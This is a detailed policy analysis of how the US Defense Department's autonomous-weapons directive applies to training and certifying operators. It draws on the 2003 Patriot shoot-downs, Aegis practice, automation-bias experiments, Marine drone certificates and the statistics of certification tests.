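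Paragraph 1.1.a.(2) extends the directive's scope to design, development and testing, so Horowitz goes too far in arguing that nothing in the directive regulates research, prototyping or experimentation. The claim fairly describes senior review, which starts only when a weapon is about to enter formal development.

Paragraph 2.9.b.(7) sets no deadline for certification and does not mention fielding. On a strict reading, the crew in a live-fire trial need certificates, but on Horowitz's reading they don't. The strict reading is hard to apply to a new weapon, because the trial crew may be the first people to operate it and the TTPs may still be in draft. Certificates clearly have to be ready before operational use, when commanders must keep within the operators' training. Even if trial crews don't need certificates, a programme office should train them and record what it taught them, because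 the fielding review will depend on that evidence.

### When procedures decide the category

A weapon's category can depend heavily on what its crew does. For example, a homing missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous because of the procedures its operators follow. The area that the missile's seeker can see when it switches on is called the "acquisition basket".

Suppose a crew fires such a missile at a warship using a position that is ten minutes old by the time the seeker switches on. At 18 knots, the ship has moved three nautical miles. If the seeker detects ships only within two miles, the warship may be outside its search area and a ferry inside it. A trained crew would get a fresher position, check for other shipping or hold fire, whereas an untrained crew would launch the missile and let it attack whatever it found.

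ChinaTalk's interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes a pilot who fires a radar-seeking missile at a radar they believe is a legitimate target. The missile flies some distance, switches on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it without supervision. With the Harpy drone, nobody picks out a particular radar before launch. A pilot who fired the missile towards a valley in the hope that it held a radar would be using it much like a Harpy with a short flight time.

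A weapon's official category depends on its intended use, so one bad shot does not change it. But if crews regularly took such shots, their commander would be using the weapon autonomously without approval. Paragraph 2.12.a requires commanders to use a weapon in line with its "approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous" and its operators' training.

Just Security reports that some weapons can operate fully autonomously, but that "doctrine and policy alone" make them semi-autonomous in the field. These weapons depend on the rules even more than missiles do, because physics limits what a missile's seeker can detect. Their software could choose the target, and the only safeguard is an operator who knows that the rules forbid this and how to keep that mode off.

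### Three examples

The table applies the questions to three systems, assuming that a force is fielding all of them.

| Question | Ship's automatic defence gun | Loitering munition with both modes | Target-recommendation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it within scope? | Yes | Yes | Probably not, if it is separate from any weapon |
| What type is it? | Operator-supervised autonomous, in automatic mode | Autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on the mode | Neither, if it is not a weapon |
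| Does it need senior review? | No | Yes, unless the force intends only semi-autonomous use | No |
| Must the service certify operators? | Yes | Yes, for every mode it intends to use | Not under this directive |

#### The ship's gun

Since 1980, the US Navy has used the Phalanx, a large Gatling gun, to protect ships from missiles and aircraft. According to Horowitz, an operator normally controls it directly but can switch on an automatic mode when there are too many threats for a human to track. It has protected ships from Houthi missiles in the Red Sea.

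Horowitz explains that the Phalanx needs no senior review because it is "purely defensive". The exemption also requires that an operator can intervene and that the targets are equipment, so a defensive gun that selected people as targets would need review.

The ChinaTalk interview describes such guns as running on essentially deterministic, old-fashioned AI. This makes their behaviour easier to teach than a learned model's, but the Navy still has to certify the operators. If the Navy mounted a similar gun on an uncrewed vessel, the exemption for defending uncrewed vessels could apply, and the certified operator might be hundreds of miles away.

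#### The loitering munition

A loitering munition is a drone that flies around until it or its operator finds a target, then dives into the target. Just Security says earlier versions of one such weapon, the Switchblade 600, could keep chasing a selected target after losing the data link. Operators flew these versions until the final dive. This use was semi-autonomous because a person had chosen the target.

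Suppose a software update adds a mode in which a drone searches an area and picks its own targets. On Scharre's reading, a weapon with an autonomous mode must go to senior review. The directive's text is slightly narrower, because it exempts semi-autonomous weapons without modes "in which they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A service could therefore argue that it does not intend to use the new mode and needs no review.

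That argument depends on the service teaching operators to recognise the forbidden mode, keep it off and refuse requests to use it. Disabling the mode in the software would be safer. If the service later decided to use the mode, the weapon would need senior review and the operators would need training in how the drone selects targets, even if they were already certified in the semi-autonomous mode.

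#### The target-recommendation tool

A software tool ranks possible targets on a staff officer's screen, and the officer approves a target and sends it to a separate drone crew. Whether the directive covers the tool depends on whether it is a "weapon system". The directive's glossary leaves the definition of that term to the Defense Department's dictionary. CSIS reports that people still apply the directive's definition of autonomy to the drone or munition that delivers the force, which leaves the software out.

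Gallego (2026) also lists AI "decision support systems" separately from autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. His letter gives one senator's classification and has no authority over what the directive means.

The directive arguably covers some of these tools, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy for "cuing potential targets to operators" and for ranking selected targets. If the software is built into a weapon's fire-control system, the weapon's operators have to understand it. The same software on a headquarters computer probably falls outside the directive, although it may influence far more strikes. The Maven Smart System, which CSIS describes as built for intelligence and targeting, became a formal Pentagon programme in March 2026.

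The drone crew in this example still needs certificates for the drone, but can earn them without knowing how the tool ranks targets. The officer who relies on the ranking may not need a certificate. If the software sent targets straight to the drones and they attacked without anyone's approval, at least the drones would be part of an autonomous weapon system, and the service would have to work out who was operating it.

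### Who is an operator

On any ordinary reading of the glossary, someone who launches 50 drones operates all of them, but it is less clear what that person's certificate must cover. Training has to apply to "the system in question", which is the whole swarm if the drones coordinate with one another. An operator who has trained on one drone may not know how 50 of them divide up targets or what they do after losing ten.

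CSIS finds that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small attack drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. If a US unit worked this way, the pilot would plainly be an operator and the engineer probably would not, but the commander would be harder to classify.

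Under the glossary, a weapon is semi-autonomous only if "an operator" selects its targets. If the commander selects the target and the pilot only carries out that choice, the commander is acting as the operator and should have a certificate. Paragraph 1.2.b suggests otherwise, because it lists people who authorise, direct and operate weapons as separate groups. A service could rely on that list to certify only the pilot, but the commander, whose choice of target made the weapon semi-autonomous, would then have no certificate.

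The problem grows as the commander's decisions move further from the attack. Horowitz imagines a commander authorising a future uncrewed combat aircraft to attack enemy bombers, which it finds and fires at without a pilot's approval. He holds the commander accountable for the use of force, but under a narrow definition of "operator", the only operators might be the ground crew who started the aircraft.

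Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, argues that policy should stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon and instead define human judgment throughout the engagement process. This is a proposal for future policy, but a service can already apply the idea when it decides whom to certify. It will meet the duty on either reading of "operator" if it certifies the person at the controls and anyone who chooses the targets, sets the area and time limits or switches on the autonomous mode.

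## Deciding what operators must learn

After deciding whom to certify, a service has to decide what those people need to know. Paragraph 2.9.b.(8) of the 2023 text requires operators and commanders to understand a weapon's autonomy, but leaves the services to turn that standard into lessons. For the crew of the airbase battery, the content might look like this:

| Words in the standard | What the crew would have to know |
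|---|---|
| "functioning" | What makes the computer label something as a rocket, and which switch settings allow it to fire |
| "capabilities" | How many rockets the battery can handle at once, and at what range |
| "limitations" | Which friendly aircraft can look like a rocket, and how often the display shows rockets that don't exist |
| "realistic operational conditions" | How all this changes in heavy air traffic, or when the link to headquarters fails |
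| "possible adversary actions" | What jamming and decoys look like on the display |

### Building the course

The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 refers to the October 2019 version of Directive 1322.18 for general training policy. Instruction 5000.95, from 2022, covers human systems integration, which means planning the equipment, the crew and the training together. The services set the detailed rules on courses, for example in Army Regulation 350-1.

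Course writers start with a task analysis, which lists everything each crew member does in steps specific enough for an instructor to observe. This is fairly easy for a weapon that the crew operates mostly by hand. In automatic mode most of the work is mental, and a careless analyst can write only "monitor the system", which is too vague to teach. An instructor can teach more specific tasks, such as comparing a track's speed with that of a transport aircraft coming in to land, or explaining what the battery will do when its launchers go from standby to ready.

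The analysts also have to find out how crews use the equipment in practice. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) describes a fault in the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, whose computer tracked incoming missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists had written a software patch but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for long periods without a reboot, which is what crews did. An analyst who had spent a few days with a deployed battery would probably have noticed the long running times, and a one-line instruction to reboot could have limited the error until the patch arrived.

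The writers then turn each task into a training objective. In US military practice, an objective consists of the task, the conditions in which the trainee performs it and the standard for passing. Most of the directive's demands go into the conditions. An objective for the airbase crew might be to stop the battery from firing at a friendly drone with a failed transponder while 12 rockets approach. Without the drone, the crew can pass by letting the machine do everything.

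The Army uses these objectives in a system training plan, which sets out who needs training, where they will get it and what equipment they will practise on. The choice of simulator probably matters more for autonomous weapons than for others, because it would be too dangerous to fly a friendly aircraft towards a live battery to test whether the crew recognises it. If the simulator can't produce false tracks, crews may not see one until they are in combat.

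The course teaches the tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), so they must be drafted first. Trial crews then find the mistakes in both. Suppose the draft requires the airbase crew to ring the control tower before turning on automatic mode, but trials show that the call takes 40 seconds and rockets arrive in 30. More training won't fix this, so the unit has to change the procedure, perhaps by keeping a line to the tower open throughout the shift.

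The first units to receive a weapon learn to use it through new-equipment training, usually from a visiting team that may include the manufacturer's staff. These instructors know the machine very well but may know less about how it behaves in crowded airspace with tired users. The Army separately teaches commanders and staff how to fight with new equipment, which is useful here because paragraph 2.9.b.(8) also covers commanders. Once the team leaves, the service's schools and the units take over the training. If a software update changes how the weapon picks targets, the course writers should revisit the task analysis.

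The reforms of 2025 and 2026 have changed the organisations around this process more visibly than the training rules. In August 2025 the department ordered an end to its joint system for approving requirements, whose manual the 2023 text still cites. That October the Army merged its Training and Doctrine Command, which wrote the standard guidance for course developers, into a new Transformation and Training Command. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Hegseth had ordered the department to create a portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a revised memo in November meant to speed up how counter-drone weapons are bought and fielded.

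These changes are not known to have altered what a training plan must contain, but they may have, so a programme office should check for newer versions of Directive 1322.18, Instruction 5000.95 and its own service's regulations. Even if the required content is the same, faster fielding will leave course writers less time.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The best-documented failure to meet a standard like the directive's involved the Patriot missile system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator has to authorise each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the battery fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode would make Patriot an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system under the directive's 2023 version.

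In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the trouble to the origins of Patriot's automatic mode. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had worked with Patriot on and off for more than 35 years. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the company had adapted its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace, where a computer is much more likely to misidentify something.

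When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each interception, so crews switched to automatic mode. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but there was no accident. Hawley writes that the Army came home overconfident, then shortened the training and put less experienced people in the crews.

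A Patriot missile shot down an RAF Tornado early on 23 March 2003, local time, as the aircraft descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings. The Patriot crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The aircraft did not reply to an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, an automatic radio challenge that friendly aircraft are meant to answer. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

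To give themselves a chance to check targets before firing, commanders then had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire. By Hawley's account, radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who ran the air battle from the battalion's command post, only wanted to prepare to shoot and gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired by itself. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18.

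The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* reported that he had been on a bombing run near Karbala on 2 April. The standby procedure was then less than two weeks old.

### How far training was to blame

The British board described the Patriot crew as "fully trained" but also listed training among the causes. The Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their lessons had covered generic threats but not Iraq's own weapons or how to spot a false alarm.

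The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, reached a similar conclusion about Patriot's operation in Iraq. Its task force found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles in 30 days while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. The task force estimated that the deployed Patriot units, about 60 in all, could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

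Those numbers would make a good first lesson for any crew. Suppose Patriot mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in every 100,000 observations. Two million observations would produce 20 false alarms, against nine real missiles, so any single alarm would more likely be false than true. The real error rate may have been quite different, but a crew that had learned only that the system was reliable had no reason to make this calculation.

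Hawley, whose laboratory examined the shoot-downs for the Army, blames the way the Army measured success. Courses concentrated on getting crews certified and into the duty rotation, and the Army judged crews by how well they performed set drills. In his view, an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever mode it is in. He had warned of the dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992 and in Hawley (1994), *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command*, which an Army research institute published nine years before the war.

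Investigators disagreed about individual blame. US Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight and argues that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Ricks reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) that White's father, a former combat pilot, didn't hold the crews responsible.

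Better training might not have saved either aircraft. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including a fault in the Tornado's IFF equipment that its crew didn't know about. A working IFF reply would have prevented the engagement. The Defense Science Board put poor IFF performance first among the three shortfalls it identified, ahead of Patriot's operating methods. Ding attributes the 2003 Patriot accidents to flaws in how the military buys and develops software. The British and American investigators also shared information, so their agreement about training is weaker evidence than two fully separate inquiries would have provided, though no inquiry ruled out training as a factor.

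#### The same failings under today's clauses

Directive 3000.09 did not exist in 2003. The table applies the 2023 text to the same facts.

| Failing | Source | Clause it would breach |
|---|---|---|
| Crews learned to trust the system too readily | Ministry of Defence, Defense Science Board, Hawley | 2.9.b.(8), which requires crews to understand limitations |
| Lessons left out false alarms and Iraq's own weapons | Ministry of Defence | 2.9.b.(8), on realistic conditions |
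| Drills took the place of judgment | Hawley | 2.9.b.(7), on training people to exercise judgment |
| The tactical director didn't know, or forgot, that "ready" meant "fire" | Hawley | 2.9.b.(8), on commanders' understanding, and possibly 1.2.a.(3) and 2.9.b.(6), on clear controls |
| Operation stayed largely automatic among thousands of friendly flights | Defense Science Board | 2.9.b.(8), on reviewing doctrine and TTPs |
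| The Army cut training after 1991 despite near misses | Hawley | 2.9.b.(8), on periodic review |
| The computer's definition of a hostile missile was too broad | Ministry of Defence | 2.9.b.(1) and (2), on design and testing, but no training clause |
| The battery had no direct link to battalion headquarters and lacked one set of IFF codes | Ministry of Defence | Arguably 2.12.b, on using weapons with appropriate care, but no training clause |

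The breaches of paragraph 2.9.b.(8) are the clearest, because a crew that had never practised spotting a false alarm could hardly have understood the system's limitations. Paragraph 2.9.b.(7) is much harder to enforce. The Army could honestly have certified the crew of the battery that shot down the Tornado, because they had completed their training, even though it had taught them the wrong thing.

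The F/A-18 case also shows why it matters that the certification clause treats operators and commanders differently. The fatal order came from a battalion command post, not from a launcher crew. If the Army read "operator" narrowly, the tactical director might still not need a certificate.

Senior officials might not catch these problems either, because Patriot would probably be exempt from their review as a supervised defence against incoming missiles.

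### The Navy's approach with Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system defends ships and has almost the same modes as the Army's Patriot, including one that launches missiles without human input. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the two systems to examine automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. It argues that the Army's methods favoured the machine's decisions, while the Navy's favoured people's.

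Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors help identify a contact, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might malfunction and told crews to send aircraft to look at a contact that didn't reply. The Patriot crews needed to learn, similarly, that a contact isn't necessarily hostile because it fails to reply.

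But the same passage of the manual told crews to assume that the contact was an enemy if time was short and the correct reply didn't come. The Patriot crew had about a minute and no reply from the Tornado, so they might well have fired under the Navy's rule too.

Aegis crews have also made the opposite mistake of disregarding the system when it was right. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to the Georgetown study, Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one. Training them only to distrust the system would not have helped. The 1991 manual came out after the shootdown, so it isn't evidence of what the Vincennes crew had learned.

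More recently, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. Fabey reported in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that both crew members ejected safely. The shoot-down alone shows nothing about the ship's training, but it is evidence that the Navy has not solved the problem.

Two services can teach crews to treat very similar machines differently, and documents and a few accidents don't establish which approach is safer. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, with requalification where the technology requires it. A service that required requalification after a software change would go beyond the directive.

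### Experiments on knowledge and trust

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it more sensibly. The experiment involved 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their features and practised on five. They then had either ten or seven seconds to identify each of ten more, with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still under test.

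People with the least AI background had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. The researchers liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. Participants who did better in the practice rounds were also less likely to change their answers.

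A short briefing on AI might therefore leave an operator more trusting than no briefing, which would be a concern for general courses such as the curriculum ordered by NSPM-11. The experiment doesn't prove this, because the researchers compared people who already had different backgrounds and did not train anyone. Changing an answer also wasn't always a mistake, since the advice was often correct.

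In a May 2025 experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
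| Followed wrong AI advice when they received it, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was still under test | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The last two rows are encouraging for course designers. Cadets relied more on an adviser described as better tested, whether human or AI, while the public barely distinguished between the two descriptions. Operators of a weapon with learned software also need to base their reliance on how well it has been tested.

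However, the cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. The measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer, but the result suggests that training against overtrust won't automatically prevent a mistake like the one on the Vincennes. A syllabus needs exercises in which the machine is right and the crew's first impression is wrong, as well as the reverse.

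The researchers say they cannot prove that training caused the difference. The cadets were already better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public, although the adjusted figures account for this. The cadets had also volunteered for the study, and the public had taken the survey three years earlier. A 12-minute survey is also very different from a night shift at a Patriot console. In particular, it didn't test whether people notice a problem when the machine gives no alert.

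### Whether anyone can monitor a machine that rarely fails

Besides criticizing bad courses, Hawley argues that people are very poor at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. He considers reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation". In 2004 an Army general described the Patriot crews' problem to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Operators who rarely intervene also lose the skill. Simulators help, but it is hard to train for the extreme situations in which human intervention is most needed.

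Other specialists share the concern. *The AI Danger In the Making*, from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, cites a National Academies study which concluded from decades of research that automation leaves people with a poor understanding of what a system is doing. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats brittle and opaque behaviour as a design problem that operators can't fix. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely set by the time a force fields the weapon.

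The Army's experience after 2003 partly supports this. The Army added incidents like the Iraq shoot-downs to the course and taught trainees to question the system's identifications. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

But the Army had not fully tried better training. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) had written a report on it, *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*. Eleven years later, Hawley wrote that courses were not much longer, that crews changed jobs before they became proficient, and that the Army had not adopted the new approaches that researchers recommended. He still supports highly automated air defence, provided that crews treat the system as fallible and build their skill on "tough cases". He also wants developers to be able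 to redesign the system when trials with users go badly.

The Defense Science Board likewise wanted changes to Patriot's software and displays as well as its training. In the F/A-18 case, a warning on the tactical director's display that a launcher would fire as soon as it was ready might have stopped him from giving the order, however tired or bored he was. He would still have needed training to understand the warning.

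Doctrine can also reduce the need for vigilance by limiting when crews use automatic mode, but limits that are too strict can leave forces exposed to attack. After the F/A-18 shoot-down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Getting approval often took too long to stop a ballistic missile, and Hawley considers it lucky that no more missiles arrived. On a smaller scale, the commander of the airbase battery would also have to choose between risking the friendly drones by leaving automatic mode on and risking the base by turning it off. A course can prepare a commander to make that decision before the shift starts, and making it doesn't require anyone to stay alert for 24 hours.

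## Certifying operators and renewing the certificate

Paragraph 2.9.b.(7) of the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires the service secretaries and a few other senior officials to certify that operators "have been trained" in the weapon's capabilities, doctrine, and tactics, techniques and procedures. These officials can't examine thousands of operators themselves, but the paragraph doesn't specify who signs on their behalf, whether a certificate covers a person or a crew, what evidence supports it or when it expires. Each service has to settle these points in its own rules.

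The Department of Defense memo *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (July 2025) ordered the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs to exclude drones of up to 55 pounds from the joint minimum training standards. It left operator training and qualifications to the military departments, and told organisations outside those departments to follow the Secretary of the Army's standards. The memo does not mention Directive 3000.09, so a small drone that counts as an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon still needs certified operators. But the Army and the Navy Department, which includes the Marine Corps, can set different standards for the same drone.

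### The Marine Corps' drone certificates

The Marine Corps' *Approved Training Requirements for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2025), a message to the whole service, created one such scheme, with six pilot courses and eight certificates, all for individuals. Four of the certificates are for instructors, and the table shows the other four.

| Certificate | Entry requirements | Course length | What the holder may do |
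|---|---|---|---|
| Basic drone operator | An online module and 20 hours on a simulator | 80 hours | Fly unarmed missions |
| Attack drone operator | The basic certificate | 120 hours | Use armed drones |
| Payload specialist | None | 40 hours | Fit drones with warheads |
| Attack drone leader | Rank of sergeant or above | 16 hours | Build attack drones into a unit's plans |

A certified instructor runs each course from approved material. The training chief in the Marine's unit, or a designated administrator, then checks that the Marine has met the requirements and enters the certificate in the Corps' training database. Certification therefore depends mainly on completing the course, and the message sets no pass mark. Marines who already have the skills can apply for a certificate through their colonel, and regional training centres can assess people against a performance checklist.

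The Marine Corps certification has some gaps under Directive 3000.09. The database codes record the holder's role, such as "attack drone operator", but not the drone's model or software. The message describes the courses as teaching fundamental skills that do not depend on the platform, whereas paragraph 2.9.b.(7) requires training in "system capabilities". If a Marine qualified on a drone flown entirely by hand and the unit then received one that can lock on to a vehicle and finish the attack alone, the certificate would still be valid. But the Marine might not know what makes the new drone lose its target or pick up another. The Corps would need to add a short course and a separate record for each model.

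The message does not cite the directive, so the Corps may not have written the scheme with it in mind. The directive excludes manually guided munitions, and a drone that its pilot steers all the way to the target probably counts as one. The exclusion no longer fits once the drone can home in on the target by itself.

The leader's certificate goes further than the directive, which requires certificates only for operators. The course covers how to assess threats, what the drones can do and how to coordinate them with other weapons. But the course is by far the shortest of the four, and a sergeant can take it without having flown a drone.

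The message sets no expiry date for the certificates. Any requirement to stay current would be in the Corps' training and readiness manual for small drones, which the message cites. The courses have changed quickly. The Marine Corps' *Guidance for the Fielding of the Neros Archer* set out short-term training for an attack drone that units began to receive in September 2025. The December message replaced that training after about three months and ordered formal versions of its own pilot courses by 1 July 2026.

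On 2 July the Marine Corps (2026) announced a Robotics Integration Group at Twentynine Palms, California, to standardise drone training and instructor qualifications. The group was recruiting an intelligence officer to play the enemy while it develops courses, along with a specialist in electronic warfare. Both should help operators understand "possible adversary actions", as the directive requires. The group also distributes approved training updates to the regional centres, but the announcement does not require Marines who already hold certificates to take them.

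### Handling the machine or judging it

The US Army certifies air-defence crews through numbered gunnery tables, a series of exercises that progress from basic drills to a simulated air battle in front of evaluators. A crew certificate shows how people work together, which matters for the airbase battery, where one crew member calls the control tower and another watches the hold-fire control. The certificate becomes less meaningful whenever someone leaves the crew. A unit-level exercise would also test the link between the battery and its headquarters, where the fatal order in the 2003 F/A-18 shoot-down originated.

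The Army has also created a technical job for drone specialists. Lawrence (2026), in *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators*, reported that the first ten warrant officers completed the course at Fort Bragg on 2 October. According to Fletcher (2026), in *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*, they will advise commanders on how best to deploy autonomous systems. The job is a career specialty and does not certify anyone to operate a particular weapon, so a robotics technician who operates a weapon covered by the directive would still need a certificate for it.

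| Scheme | Who qualifies | What it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|
| Army air-defence gunnery tables | A crew | Handling, unless evaluators add false tracks and friendly aircraft |
| Marine basic drone operator | An individual | Handling |
| Marine attack drone operator | An individual | Handling and tactics |
| Marine attack drone leader | An individual | Planning |
| Army robotics technician | An individual | Advice on using autonomous systems |

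The published descriptions of the Marine and Army drone courses do not mention any test of whether operators know when to distrust the machine. This hardly matters for a drone flown by hand, which has little automation to distrust. It matters a great deal for the gunnery tables, where Hawley's complaint about set drills applies, because a crew that knows the script can pass without making a difficult decision.

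### How many test runs a certificate needs

A test of judgment needs enough runs to separate skill from luck. Suppose the airbase simulator shows an operator 20 false targets, such as friendly drones that the computer has labelled as rockets. The operator stops the battery from firing at 18 of them, a score of 90%.

The operator's true rate, the share they would get right over a very large number of similar runs, could be quite different from the score. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true rates that fit a score. In its formula, *p* is the score (0.9), *n* is the number of runs (20), and *z* is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence.

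Centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*) = 0.996 ÷ 1.192 = 0.836

Margin = *z* ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) = 1.644 × √0.0069 = 0.137

The interval is 0.836 ± 0.137, or about 70% to 97%. The operator might therefore let the battery fire at three friendly drones in 10, or at only three in 100, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

If the service sets the pass mark at 18 out of 20, operators of different ability have these chances of passing:

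| True rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 70% | 4% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 95% | 92% |

The test keeps out most very poor operators. But if the service wants operators who are right 90% of the time, the test will fail about a third of those who exactly meet that standard and pass about a fifth of those who are right only 80% of the time. Resits let through more of the weaker group, because an operator who is right 80% of the time has about a 50% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

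Raising the pass mark to 20 out of 20 would not prove that an operator meets the 90% standard either, because the confidence interval for a perfect score still goes down to 84%. An operator would need to score 35 out of 35, 96 out of 100 or 189 out of 200 to put the whole interval above 90%. At five minutes a run, 200 runs would take each operator almost 17 hours.

Few services would spend that long on one part of an exam. It would be more practical to screen out the weakest operators with a short test and pool the results to judge the course. If ten operators take 20 runs each and get 180 of the 200 right, the interval for the group is roughly 85% to 93%. That is precise enough for the course writers to judge whether the training works, but it doesn't establish that any one operator is competent.

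The test also needs real rockets, with a separate pass mark for them, because an operator who stops the battery every time would score 100% on false targets and leave the base undefended. The false targets have to vary, because an operator who sees the same friendly drone 20 times has only shown that they can recognise that drone. Exam results will probably overstate how well operators perform on shift, since they expect tricks in an exam but may work for months without seeing a false target.

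### When the software changes

Even a well-designed test measures how an operator works with only one version of the weapon. The Department of Defense requires several checks when the weapon changes, but they mostly concern the weapon rather than the operator.

The retesting under Section 3 of the 2023 text covers critical safety features and any new "operating states", which are conditions such as standby or ready to fire. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order extra tests of how the weapon behaves in a new state. If an update changes the ways the weapon can switch between states, the whole system may need retesting.

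Paragraph 1.2.c.(2) requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what reviewers approved before. The comparison is with the approved version, not the most recent one, so as the paragraph is worded, a service can't avoid review by splitting a big change into many small ones. The reviewers would check the training again before fielding, except for exempt weapons such as the airbase battery.

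In all other cases, the directive provides only for the periodic review in paragraph 2.9.b.(8), which covers the training course. A service could therefore rewrite the course after an update without ever retraining the people who took the old one.

Suppose the airbase crew certifies once a year, just after the battery has received new software, and developers then issue an update every eight weeks. The crew works with the version it was certified on for only the first eight weeks. By the end of the year it is using software six versions newer, although none of its certificates have expired.

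Eight weeks is slow by the standards of the July 2025 drone memo, which calls for nightly retraining of models on each day's data and for software updates "within hours", after an automated cybersecurity check and quick approval by a commander. If a unit installed a new model every night, a one-year certificate would cover more than 300 versions. The cybersecurity check would detect a security flaw but might not reveal that the drone had started to confuse tractors with armoured vehicles. If the drone is an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, Section 3 still applies and requires more than that check.

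#### Retraining after every update

The simplest rule is to retrain operators every time the software changes. Nobody has to decide which changes matter, and an inspector can check compliance by comparing the date of the last software change with the date of the operator's last training.

Training operators on every update takes time. If the airbase has 40 operators and each update requires four hours of training, six updates a year will take 960 operator-hours, not counting the instructors' preparation. Crews who spend four hours learning about a change to the menu colours may also stop paying attention before an update that matters. The rule could be dangerous if it delayed an urgent repair. For the Patriot clock fault of 1991, the best course would have been to install the patch and brief the crews as soon as possible.

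#### Retraining when the weapon's behaviour changes

A second option is to use the tests that Section 3 already requires. Testers run the old and new versions through the same simulated attacks and compare what each labels as a rocket, how quickly it fires and what it displays. If the differences don't affect the crew's decisions, the crew gets a written note. If the new version treats slow, low-flying drones differently, operators get a briefing and a few simulator runs before they use automatic mode again. A new operating state could require a new certificate.

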